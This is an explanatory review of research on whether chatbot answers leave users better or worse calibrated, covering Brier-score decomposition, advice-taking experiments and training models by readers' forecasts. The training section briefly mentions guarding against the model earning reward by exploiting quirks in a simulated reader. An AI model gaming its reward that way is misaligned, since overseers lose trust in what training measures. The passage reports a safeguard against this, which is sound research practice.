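# Measuring whether AI conversations leave users better or worse calibrated over time

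## What calibration is and how a change in it is scored

Calibration is the match between how confident a person is and how often they are right. Someone who says "I'm 80% sure" about a hundred things is well calibrated at that level if they are right about eighty of them, and overconfident if they are right about only sixty. Psychologists and weather forecasters have measured calibration for decades. It is now relevant to artificial intelligence because many people ask chatbots questions and believe some of the answers. These chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write text.

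Developers mostly test AI systems on the quality of their answers, such as the share of a fixed list of questions that a model gets right. These tests don't measure users' confidence, and a user can doubt a right answer or be certain of a wrong one. A user can also become more accurate but worse calibrated, if their confidence rises faster than their accuracy.

There is direct evidence that readers' confidence in an answer depends on more than whether it is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a question with a model's explanation of its answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct, without showing them the probability the model had assigned to it. Participants tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did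 not improve accuracy. When the researchers reworded the explanations to express more doubt when the model's probability was lower, participants got better at judging how likely the answers were to be correct.

### Confidence against accuracy

A person is calibrated if, over the long run, for every probability they use, that proportion of the statements they assign it to are true. A single answer therefore can't show whether someone is calibrated. In *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of the early experiments, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) explain that someone who gives a statement a 70% chance of being true has not made a mistake just because it turns out to be false. But if they give 70% to ten thousand independent statements and only 25 are true, something is wrong with their probabilities.

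Researchers usually plot calibration on a reliability diagram, which psychologists more often call a calibration curve. They group many answers by stated probability (60% to 69%, for example) and plot the share correct in each group against the group's average stated probability. A calibrated person's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

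Most people are right less often than their stated confidence implies. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) reported that people were typically right 60% of the time when they said they were 70% sure, and about 75% of the time when they said 90%. People who said they were absolutely certain were wrong about 20% of the time, and were willing to risk money on their answers. Weather forecasters are the well-known exception. In the American rain forecasts of 1967–68 that Lichtenstein and colleagues review, stated probabilities differed from observed frequencies by only 0.03 on average for the nearest forecast period.

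*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gives calibration curves for novices who worked on hard biology problems, some with access to language models and some with only the internet. Both curves ran below the diagonal, which means both groups were overconfident, but the AI users were better calibrated, with a curve somewhat closer to it. Where people said they were 100% confident, accuracy averaged about 0.45 for AI users and about 0.35 for the others.

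An overconfidence score is the average stated probability of being right minus the share of answers that are right, so a negative score means underconfidence. It is easy to compute, but overconfidence on some items can cancel out underconfidence on others. Suppose a person says 60% on half of a test and gets 80% of those items right, then says 90% on the other half and gets 70% right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so the score is zero even though the person is miscalibrated at both confidence levels.

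Discrimination is a separate skill from calibration. It is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. A common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the person was more confident in a randomly picked right answer than in a randomly picked wrong one, counting ties as half. AUROC is 1.0 when confidence separates right from wrong answers perfectly and 0.5 when confidence is unrelated to correctness.

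*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models, between estimating the average error rate and identifying which answers are wrong. The two abilities are only weakly related. On realistic factual questions, the models' AUROC clusters between 0.70 and 0.85. In the paper's example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold over half of its correct answers to reduce its error rate to 5%. A person with the same problem would have to distrust many correct answers to avoid a few wrong ones.

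Miscalibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. Zhu and Ebert, writing on forecast verification, note that a forecaster can in principle always correct miscalibration statistically after the fact, but that this doesn't improve discrimination. A user who says 90% and is right 70% of the time can learn to say 70%, but if they are equally confident in their right and wrong answers, this won help them tell which ones are wrong. One skill can also improve without the other. Baranski and Petrusic (1994), in *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments*, told people after each trial of a difficult visual task whether they had been right, and found that discrimination improved but calibration did not.

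### The Brier score

The most widely used score for stated probabilities comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted to score forecasts in a way that would not tempt forecasters to misstate what they thought. The modern version is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A perfect score is 0, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

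Brier's original formula added up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, both rain and no rain, so its scores range from 0 to 2 and are twice today's scores for a yes-or-no event. In Brier's worked table, it rained on three of ten occasions. The forecaster scored 0.19 on the old scale, while saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that a person can expect to do best on it only by reporting what they believe. A rule that is merely proper allows other reports to tie with the honest one. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) define a proper rule, for scores where higher is better, as one under which no forecast has a higher expected score than *p*, the true distribution of the outcome.

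For the Brier score the algebra is short. If someone believes that an event has probability *q* and reports *f*, their expected score is

(*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

They can't change the second part, and the first part is zero only when *f* equals *q*. If an experimenter averaged the unsquared gaps instead, a person who is 70% sure would expect a gap of 0.42 by saying 70% and 0.30 by saying 100%, so they would do better by pretending to be certain. With squared gaps, they do better by reporting honestly, with an expected score of 0.21 rather than 0.30.

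### Splitting the score

A Brier score mixes calibration with other things, and a change in it is hard to read without taking it apart. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, gave the split that most researchers now use:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To compute it, sort the answers into groups that share the same stated probability. Write *fₖ* for the stated probability in group *k*, *oₖ* for the share right in that group, *nₖ* for the number of answers in it, *N* for the number of answers in total and *ō* for the share right overall. Then:

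- reliability = (1/*N*) Σ *nₖ*(*fₖ* − *oₖ*)²
- resolution = (1/*N*) Σ *nₖ*(*oₖ* − *ō*)²
- uncertainty = *ō*(1 − *ō*)

Reliability is the average squared distance from the diagonal of the reliability diagram. Despite its name, it measures error, so lower is better. Squaring removes the direction of the error, so researchers who want to know whether people are over- or underconfident also have to report overconfidence. Resolution measures discrimination, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on how often the event happens.

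Suppose that before using an AI system, a user says 70% on every answer and is right 60% of the time, and that afterwards the user says 90% on every answer and is right 70% of the time. The Brier score is 0.25 both before (0.6 × 0.3² + 0.4 × 0.7²) and after (0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9²). The last two columns of the table show how much the same gain in accuracy could have improved the score if the user's confidence had been better calibrated.

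| | Before AI | After AI | After, saying 70% on everything | After, saying 90% on half and 50% on half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share right | 60% | 70% | 70% | 70% (90% and 50% in the two halves) |
| Overconfidence | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Reliability | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

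Accuracy rose by ten points and overconfidence doubled, but the two changes cancelled in the Brier score, so someone who looked only at that score would miss both. The figures are plausible, since they are close to the typical results that Koriat and colleagues reported for people without AI. A Brier score of 0.25 is poor, because anyone can get it on true-or-false questions by giving 50% as their confidence every time.

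For a weather forecaster, the uncertainty term describes the weather, which the forecaster cannot change. But in most experiments on people's knowledge, the scored event is "my answer is right", so *ō* is the person's own accuracy. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest calling the term "knowledge" in that case, and Baranski and Petrusic write it as accuracy times one minus accuracy. They also point out that resolution cannot exceed it, which is why some researchers divide resolution by it before comparing people.

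If AI changes how often people are right, it also changes the uncertainty term, which is largest at 50% accuracy and shrinks on both sides. This can worsen the Brier score even when people get more answers right. Zhang and colleagues estimate that access to language models raised their novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, which by itself raises the uncertainty term from about 0.05 to about 0.14. A novice with perfect calibration and no discrimination at both points would get more than three times as many answers right but have a Brier score nearly three times as bad.

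One way to avoid this is to score an event that the person cannot affect. With true-or-false statements, the experimenter can ask for the probability that the statement is true. The Brier score stays the same, because being 70% sure that a statement is false is the same as giving it a 30% chance of being true. Only the division of the score into uncertainty, reliability and resolution changes. Suppose half the statements are true, and the user above answers "true" and "false" equally often and equally well. Uncertainty is then 0.25 both before and after. Reliability goes from 0.01 to 0.04, as it did in the table, and resolution now does the same. The gain in accuracy is now counted as better resolution, which is arguably the right place for it, but the added overconfidence cancels its effect on the Brier score.

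The split does not show whether people became better calibrated by knowing more or by claiming less. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a 1962 experiment by Stuart Oskamp in which psychology undergraduates used personality-test profiles to judge whether hospital patients were psychiatric or medical cases. Students he trained in accuracy went from 67% to 73% right, while their confidence stayed at 78%. Students he trained in calibration lowered their confidence from 78% to 74% and remained 68% right. Both groups became better calibrated, but only the second learned anything about the limits of its judgment.

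We should expect a useful AI system to produce something like the first route. In 16 experiments by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, accuracy ranged from 43% to 92% depending on the people and the questions, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. People adjust their confidence to the difficulty of a test, but not enough, so they are overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. Anything that makes the questions easier will therefore tend to reduce overconfidence, whether or not users have become better judges of what they know.

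### Is calibration worth wanting?

Good calibration can be easy to achieve. If half the statements in a set are true, a person who says 50% to every one is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which are true. Forecasters have long known this. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) observes that reliable forecasts are not difficult to produce if they don't have to be informative, and Lichtenstein and colleagues worried that people in calibration training would realize they could answer every question with the base rate.

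The objection is right about calibration on its own, which is a reason to report accuracy and discrimination as well. On those measures, the person who always says 50% does no better than chance, with 50% accuracy if they have to guess, an AUROC of 0.5 and a resolution of zero. Brier made much the same point in 1950, writing that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are, and that the most useful ones generally lie near 0 or 100%. This matters for chatbots in particular because a system that hedged every answer could move its users towards 50% on everything, and researchers who reported only calibration would count that as a success.

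This reply leaves a modest claim for calibration, and advocates of calibration do not make a larger one. *Stay calibrated* (2025), a Behavioural Insights Team guide to better decision-making, says that being well calibrated does not require perfect logic or encyclopaedic knowledge and does not guarantee good decisions. It does mean that when a person says they are 90% sure, they and others can act on that figure.

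*A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) raises a more theoretical doubt. It considers someone who gets no feedback on outcomes and faces a set of exchangeable events, which are roughly events that look alike to that person. Such a person expects to be well calibrated only if they regard the events as independent. Suppose a user takes twenty answers on an unfamiliar subject from one chatbot. The user thinks there is a 70% chance that the chatbot is sound on the subject and all twenty answers are right, and a 30% chance that all twenty are wrong. Saying 70% for each answer is reasonable, but the user will look badly calibrated because either all the answers will be right or none will.

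Kadane and Lichtenstein concluded that efforts to train people to be calibrated may be misplaced, though they suspected that the familiar findings of overconfidence would hold up. For experiments with AI, the narrower practical lesson seems to be that questions should cover many unrelated subjects, so that one judgment about the source does not determine every answer. Tests should also include many questions, because short ones give unstable estimates of calibration.

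### Beliefs, reliance and the moment of measurement

Much of the research on people and AI measures calibrated reliance, which is different from calibration despite the similar name. Calibrated reliance means following an adviser more when it is right than when it is wrong. Researchers can measure it without asking people how sure they are, for instance by measuring how far people move their answers towards the advice.

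Calibration and selective reliance can each exist without the other. Suppose a chatbot answers seven out of ten questions correctly. A user who copies all ten answers and reports 70% confidence in each is perfectly calibrated but shows no selective reliance. A second user follows the seven right answers, rejects the three wrong ones, and gets one of those three questions right unaided. This user's reliance is ideal and their accuracy is 80%, but if they claim to be certain of all ten of their answers, their overconfidence is 0.20.

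A third quantity is confidence in the adviser, which Steyvers and colleagues measured by asking participants for the probability that the model's answer was right. On the study's multiple-choice questions, which people without expertise answer at close to chance, this is probably close to the reader's own belief about the answer. The two can differ a lot on a subject the reader knows something about.

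When researchers test people matters as much as which measure they use. A test taken while people are using the AI measures the person and the tool together. A test just after the conversation measures what people took from it while it is still fresh. Only a test days or weeks later, without the AI, can show whether the people themselves have changed. Misplaced confidence is also likely to do harm at that stage, because people no longer have the AI's help but may still feel as competent as they did with it.

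There is some reason to expect that mismatch. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reviews evidence that learners tend to overestimate their understanding when they practise with support they will not have in the test. It cites a study in which students who had practised with unrestricted access to a language model did worse in a later unaided exam and did not notice the decline.

In the worked example, the user says 90% with the AI and is right 70% of the time, for a Brier score of 0.25. Suppose that a month later, without the AI, their accuracy has fallen back to 60%. If their confidence has also fallen back to 70%, they are where they started. If it has stayed at 90%, the reliability term is 0.09 and the Brier score is 0.33, which is worse than before they started using the AI.

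## One AI answer and one change of mind

The simplest way to measure how an AI answer changes someone's beliefs is to ask them a question, show them the AI's answer and ask again. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor design, where the judge is the person answering and the advisor is the person or system giving a second opinion. Researchers usually trace the design to Sniezek and Buckley's *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995), and they originally used it to study advice from other people. When Bonaccio and Dalal reviewed this research in *Advice taking and decision-making* (2006), a common finding was that people give advice too little weight.

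In a typical experiment, described in *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), thirty students estimated the dates of 15 historical events. They then saw each question again, next to their own estimate and one from a randomly chosen earlier student, and gave a final answer. They earned a small bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average, and never saw the correct dates.

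In the sample question, which asks when the Suez Canal opened, the first guess is 1905 and the adviser's is 1830. The canal opened in 1869, so someone who moved a third of the way towards the advice, to 1880, would reduce their error from 36 years to 11. The adviser's guess is slightly worse than the first guess, but it still helps because the two errors are in opposite directions and partly cancel.

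Advice reduced the students' average error from 56.2 years to 44.8. On average, the students moved only 27% of the way towards the advice, even though the advisers were about as accurate as they were. Yaniv and Kleinberger had already found this underweighting in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000) and called it egocentric discounting. Yaniv explains it by saying that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the reasons for the adviser's. Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that advisers may lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one.

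Discounting the advice made these students only slightly less accurate. In hindsight, the best weight would have averaged 0.44, but Yaniv calculates that adding 0.17, the average shortfall, to every weight would have reduced the final errors by only another 3% to 6%. Discounting may also be a sensible habit. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, argues that people carry over their caution from a world where trusting too much can have very bad results.

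### Weight of advice

The 27% is an average of a measure called weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first answer to the advice that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

A weight of 0 means that the person kept their first answer, and 1 means that they adopted the advice. Suppose someone's initial estimate is 100, the advice is 160 and their final estimate is 130. They moved 30 of the 60 points toward the advice, so the weight is 0.5. Their error falls from 50 to 20 if the truth is 150, but grows from 10 to 40 if the truth is 90. The weight is 0.5 either way, so it doesn't measure whether the advice helped. The change reduces their error only if the truth is above 115, the midpoint between their initial and final estimates.

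The same thing happened in Yaniv's third experiment, where a computer generated the advice by adding a fixed number of years to each person's own estimate or subtracting it, so that half of the advice pointed away from the truth. People gave the advice a weight of about 0.3, much as in the first experiment, but their average error barely changed (65.6 years before the advice and 63.4 after). They did give somewhat more weight to advice that pointed towards the truth, which is a weak form of calibrated reliance that an average weight doesn't show. Among the less knowledgeable half, for example, advice at a middling distance from their own estimates got a weight of 0.40 when it was helpful and 0.28 when it was not.

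The formula is also undefined when the adviser agrees with the person, because it divides by zero. When they nearly agree, it can give extreme weights. For example, someone who starts at 100, hears 102 and ends at 105 has a weight of 2.5. Researchers often replace values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1, which counts people who moved away from the advice as having ignored it.

*GPT has become financially literate* (Niszczota and Abbas, 2023) was an early use of this design with a language model. Participants solved a savings problem, saw the average answer from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and answered again. They gave the model's answer an average weight of 0.65, compared with 0.39 in a meta-analysis of earlier advice research. Participants also expected the model to score 79% on a financial literacy test, but it scored about 66%. Those who expected a higher score did not follow its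 advice more, so this overestimate doesn't seem to explain the high weight.

The 0.65 figure comes from one problem that required a calculation, so it is not a general estimate of the weight people give to AI. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants who made forecasts with advice from an "enterprise" AI gave it an average weight of 0.38, close to the usual figure for advice.

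Weight of advice also leaves out confidence, which is a more serious problem for studying calibration. Someone whose estimate already matches the AI's can't move closer to it, but may go from 60% to 90% sure. Yaniv asked the students for a range they were 95% sure contained the true date, but only before they saw the advice, so the experiment can't show whether advice made them more confident.

### Why yes-or-no questions need another measure

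Weight of advice works for dates and distances, but many questions have only two possible answers. If "no" counts as 0 and "yes" as 1, the weight can only be 0 or 1 when a person's first answer differs from the AI's, and it is undefined when the two answers match. Researchers therefore usually count how often people switch after the AI gives a different answer from theirs.

In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*, Kornowicz and Thommes (2024) asked 216 people to judge whether patients had heart disease and whether the home team had won a football match. A machine-learning model gave advice only when it disagreed with the person's first answer. People switched to the model's answer 44.77% of the time, which raised their accuracy in these cases from 37.69% to 47.47%. Always switching would have raised it to 62.31%.

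The advice was useful, and people underused it. But calculations from the published figures show that, for heart disease, people switched about 54% of the time whether the model was right or wrong. For football, they switched about 38% of the time when it was right and 37% when it was wrong. People gained because the model was right more often than they were when the two disagreed, but they showed almost no ability to tell its good advice from its bad.

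Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, distinguish over-reliance, which is accepting the AI's recommendation when it is wrong, from under-reliance, which is rejecting it when it is right. In their experiments, people judged with an AI's help whether film reviews were positive or negative. Showing them a second opinion every time reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, and overall accuracy did not change significantly.

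Counting how often users switch answers misses changes in their confidence. Asking users for a probability before and after they see the AI's answer would capture those changes, but the weight-of-advice formula also needs a probability from the AI. A chatbot that answers "that's true" hasn't given one, and treating its answer as 100% would ignore any doubt in its wording.

### Changing the detail and tone of an answer

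Wu and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by measuring how far people moved in the AI's direction, without placing the AI's answer on the scale. In their preregistered online experiment, 304 American participants judged factual claims based on questions people had typed into a search engine, and contested opinions from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds.

For each statement, participants marked their belief on a slider from 0 to 100 that excluded the midpoint. They read an AI-generated response, reported which side they thought it took, and then moved the slider again with their earlier position still marked. The researchers gave them no feedback and did not tell them that the AI was always right on the factual claims.

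The responses came in six versions, combining two levels of detail with three tones. Low-detail versions had one citation and one key fact, while high-detail versions had at least two of each and more statistics. The tone was hedged ("I'm not sure"), neutral, or assertive ("Undoubtedly").

The researchers subtracted 50 from each slider position, so that its sign showed which side the person was on and its size showed how strongly. They then calculated two measures:

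- Belief switch is 1 if the person changed sides and 0 if they did not.
- Belief shift is *a*(*x*₂ − *x*₁), where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the positions before and after, and *a* is 1 if the AI supported the statement and −1 if it opposed it.

Suppose the AI supports a claim. One person moves from 35 to 65 on the slider, and another moves from 60 to 90. Both have a belief shift of 30, but only the first has switched. A count of switches would miss the second person, who has become much more confident.

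In 28.7% of responses, people already agreed with the AI and became more confident, and in 21.0% they switched to the AI's view. In 9.0% they kept their view but held it less strongly, and in 22.1% neither their view nor their confidence changed.

People's accuracy on the factual claims rose from 63.3% to 80.0%, so the AI corrected, on net, a little under half of their mistakes. Their agreement with the AI on the opinions rose from 50.0% to 65.2%. Beliefs shifted by an average of 15.4 points on facts and 10.9 on opinions, and people who started with weaker beliefs moved further.

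High-detail responses more than doubled the odds of a switch and added about 3.7 points to the average shift. The results for tone were less straightforward:

| Tone of the AI response | Average belief shift | Odds of a switch, compared with hedged | Influence people reported (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedged | 10.6 | – | 56.7 |
| Neutral | 15.6 | About 2.1 times as high | 63.1 |
| Assertive | 13.2 | No significant difference | 61.9 |

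Wu and colleagues found that hedging reduced the AI's influence. They also suggest that sounding too confident may make an answer less persuasive. This is possible but less well supported, because their reported tests compare the neutral and assertive tones only with the hedged one, not with each other.

That should not count against hedging. All the AI's factual answers were right, so any doubt about them was misplaced, and readers always got closer to the truth by moving towards the AI's answer. A real chatbot is sometimes wrong, and Steyvers and colleagues found that hedging helps readers if it reflects the model's uncertainty.

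Because the AI's accuracy was 100%, the experiment also could not have detected people becoming too confident in wrong answers, which limits what it can show about calibration. Suppose the slider is treated as a probability and an AI response moves someone from 60% to 75% sure that a claim is true, a shift close to the average for factual claims. Their Brier score improves from 0.16 to 0.06 if the claim is true and worsens from 0.36 to 0.56 if it is false. Over many such claims, the shift improves their average score only if more than 67.5% of the claims are true, which is again the midpoint between the two answers.

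In another 19.3% of responses, people moved away from the AI's position. Some of them had misread it. Participants got the AI's side wrong in 9.8% of trials, and when the researchers measured movement relative to the side people thought the AI had taken, the share who moved away fell to 12.2%. Researchers who studied only the text of a chatbot's answers would miss these misreadings.

### Beyond a single answer

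The design's strength is that it ties a change in belief to one answer. Wu and colleagues varied detail and tone at random, so they can attribute differences between versions to the wording. They can attribute the overall rise in accuracy to the AI less confidently, because everyone saw an AI response and some people might have changed their answers just by thinking again. A comparison group without advice would show whether the AI made the difference. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) includes an experiment that randomly assigned people to receive AI advice or no advice. Confidence rose among those who saw the advice and stayed stable among the rest.

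Participants in these experiments also read a fixed piece of advice. They could not ask a follow-up question, challenge a weak argument or choose the topic, as they could with a real chatbot. There is some evidence that this matters. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people decided how much to give to charity, some of them after a conversation with a language model. When the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the full £97 all 20 times. Participants found the model more convincing than human advisers, but they gave no more after talking to it than people who had no advice. A model's answer to a single question can therefore be a poor guide to its effect on the person it talks to. The study doesn't show that conversation weakens factual advice, because a donation is not a belief about a fact.

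A single answer also gives people little chance to learn how reliable the adviser is, which they could do over repeated conversations like those in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). And when people give their second answer moments after the advice, it can't show whether the new belief lasts or whether they have learned anything they can use elsewhere.

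*Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) tested for that kind of learning with advice from other people. In the first experiment, students estimated the distances between European capitals, and the researchers looked at whether advice on one pair of cities improved the students' first guesses about the next. A comparison group got no advice, so the researchers could separate the effect of advice from the effect of practice. Across three experiments, advice did improve later first guesses, particularly when it was accurate. People can therefore learn more from an adviser than the answer itself, at least for the rest of a session on the same kind of question.

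## Scoring a model by the forecasts its readers make

Experiments on single answers measure how a text affects people. Researchers can also use that effect to grade the text, and therefore the model that wrote it. In 2024, Band and colleagues proposed grading models by their readers' forecasts. Under their proposal, a model does well if people who read its writing can put calibrated probabilities on the answers to related questions.

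### What makes a text calibrated

When a model gives a short answer such as "Los Angeles, I'm 70% sure", it is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with that confidence are right. A long passage makes many claims, so it has no single level of confidence, and a reader may later use it to answer a question nobody had in mind when the model wrote it.

Band and colleagues evaluate a model by the probabilities its readers assign. Someone asks the model for a passage *z*, later comes across a question *x*, and uses the passage to give each possible answer a probability. This forecast is *f*(*x*, *z*), and the model is linguistically calibrated if such forecasts are calibrated.

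In the paper's main example, a doctor chooses a treatment after reading a model's note about a patient. If the note names the wrong condition without any sign of doubt, the doctor treats the wrong condition. If it gives that condition a 60% chance and names the alternatives, the doctor can weigh the risks of each treatment.

Linguistic calibration depends on the reader. A passage full of "probably" might be calibrated for a reader who takes the word to mean 75% but not for one who takes it to mean 95%.

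### Turning forecasts into a training reward

Band and colleagues first trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, to express doubt. They had the model write eight passages on the same topic, and a stronger model, Claude 2, merged them into one paragraph. The more passages made a claim, the more confidently the paragraph stated it. They then trained Llama to write paragraphs like these.

The second stage uses readers' forecasts:

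1. The researchers take a trivia question with a known answer and turn it into a request for a paragraph on the subject. If the question asks which classic novel has a boy hiding in an apple barrel at sea, for example, they ask for a paragraph about that novel.
2. The model writes the paragraph and says how confident it is in its claims.
3. A simulated reader lists the answers that the paragraph offers and gives each one a probability.
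4. The model's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer, in this case *Treasure Island*.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the model to make paragraphs with high rewards more likely.

The logarithmic score is strictly proper, like the Brier score, so the model can't raise its average reward by overstating its confidence. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model's preferred one is right 60% of the time. If its paragraphs lead readers to say 60%, the average reward is −0.67. If they lead readers to say 90%, it falls to −0.98, because the large penalties when the answer is wrong outweigh the small gains when it is right. Constant hedging also lowers the average reward, to −0.69 if readers always say 50%.

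This training needed far more forecasts than the researchers could easily have collected from people, so they used a pair of small models trained to imitate Claude's forecasts. They also penalised Llama for moving too far from its starting point, which made it harder for Llama to earn rewards by exploiting quirks in the simulated reader.

### How well it worked

The researchers measured expected calibration error by grouping answers with similar stated probabilities and averaging the gap between those probabilities and the share of answers that were right. This measure resembles the reliability term of the Brier score, except that the gaps aren't squared. Their main comparison was with a version of Llama that they had rewarded only for getting facts right. Claude simulated the reader in these tests.

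| Training | Share right, human readers | Calibration error, human readers | Share right, simulated reader | Calibration error, simulated reader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewarded for correct facts | 59.6% | 0.404 | 63.3% | 0.367 |
| Taught to express doubt (first stage only) | 57.4% | 0.163 | 61.0% | 0.166 |
| Also rewarded for readers' forecasts | 60.1% | 0.116 | 64.7% | 0.108 |

Calibration improved a great deal with no loss of accuracy, but the comparison model was easy to beat. It expressed no doubt, so readers took nearly everything it wrote as certain, and its calibration error is the share of answers it got wrong. Most of the improvement came from teaching the model to express doubt at all. The forecast-based reward reduced the error further. The evidence for this further reduction is clear with the simulated reader but weaker with human readers, where the 95% confidence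 intervals for the two training stages overlap slightly.

A model could also get a low calibration error by attaching "60% sure" to every claim. Llama's confidence instead varied widely, and the calibration curves stayed close to the diagonal.

The fully trained model had a lower calibration error than GPT-4, which got 78% of the trivia questions right but had a calibration error of 0.220 with the simulated reader. Asking GPT-4 to state its uncertainty reduced its error only to 0.212.

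The training partly carried over to other subjects. Calibration error was 0.213 on school and college science questions and 0.342 on biomedical questions written by experts, compared with 0.439 and 0.620 for the version trained only on facts. A user who learned to rely on the model's percentages for trivia would therefore find them less reliable in medicine.

### Simulated readers and real ones

The close match between human and simulated results in the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because the human readers reported how confident the passages sounded rather than what they believed after reading them. Band and colleagues told them to ignore what they already knew and to take the passages literally. The readers could also see the correct answer, because part of their task was to mark whether the passage's top answer was right.

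The researchers also selected these readers carefully. Of 117 people who took a first test, 32 passed, and the best 15 on a second test did the main task. The researchers then dropped five whose labels agreed too little with Claude's. Even then, the correlation between human and simulated confidence was only 0.63 for the fully trained model's passages. The correlation between human readers was higher, at 0.89 on a small shared sample. So although the averages are similar, human and simulated readers disagree a good deal about individual passages, and inconsistency among the human readers doesn't seem to explain all of it.

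*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether simulated people can replace real ones in training. Participants read short social media posts and judged whether a person or an AI had written each one. A model gave them hints about what to look for but no verdict. The researchers collected 21,263 of these judgments, trained a small program to predict them, and rewarded the model for hints that the program predicted would lead people to the right answer. They then repeated the process with the same number of judgments from a language model told to act as a human participant.

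In a randomised experiment with 693 new participants, people were right an estimated 63.7% of the time with hints trained on human judgments and 55.1% with hints trained on simulated ones. The likely reason is that the simulated participants were too good at the task to give much information about which hints people needed. They were right 76.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the people in the first round. The program trained on human judgments, by contrast, predicted people's decisions almost as well as the data allowed.

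A simulated reader can therefore work if it learns from enough human data, although the data here covered only one task. Shu and colleagues also measured only whether people's decisions were right, so their experiment can't show whether the better hints improved people's calibration.

Real readers also differ in how they understand a stated probability. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence labels. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer. Several switched between meanings during the interview. The sample is too small to show how common each reading is, but a simulated reader that always treats "85% confident"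 as an 85% chance of being right will miss this variation.

In an experiment with 5,151 people, the same researchers found that confidence labels and sources had small effects on how people saw a chatbot's answer. These effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Someone who regularly finds out how a chatbot's answers turned out might therefore pay more attention to its record than to its wording.

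In Band and colleagues' method, the forecast *f*(*x*, *z*) depends only on the question and the passage, while a regular user also remembers earlier answers. That user will probably discount a "90% sure" claim after several have turned out wrong, and may stop noticing hedges if every answer so far has been good. Their definition allows the question to come up long after the reading, but their human readers still had the passage in front of them. A month later, a reader might remember the claim but forget the "60%" that came with it.

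### The gap between a model's confidence and its readers'

Most chatbot answers don't come with percentages, so readers have to judge how much to trust them from the explanation. Steyvers and colleagues compared those judgments with the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model gave to its chosen option. For short trivia answers, they asked the model whether its answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true".

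The 301 participants each rated 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o. The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than chance, so most of the useful information in the models' probabilities did not reach them.

Readers' calibration error was also much higher than the models', though the choice of questions may have exaggerated the gap. The researchers picked questions to cover low and high model confidence about evenly, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. People used to more reliable answers would overestimate the models' accuracy on this set. The choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were poor at discriminating between correct and incorrect answers.

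In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the wording ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest versions gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Average AUROC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest versions.

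Each participant saw all three levels of confidence regardless of how sure the model was. The finding that honest wording helps readers comes from a later analysis that kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's probability. No participant used a chatbot that consistently hedged when it should, so the result can't show whether people would come to rely on honest hedges or to ignore them.

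Better-placed confidence also did not lead to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. They could tell more often that an answer was doubtful, but they didn't know enough to give a better one, which they could have looked up outside an experiment.

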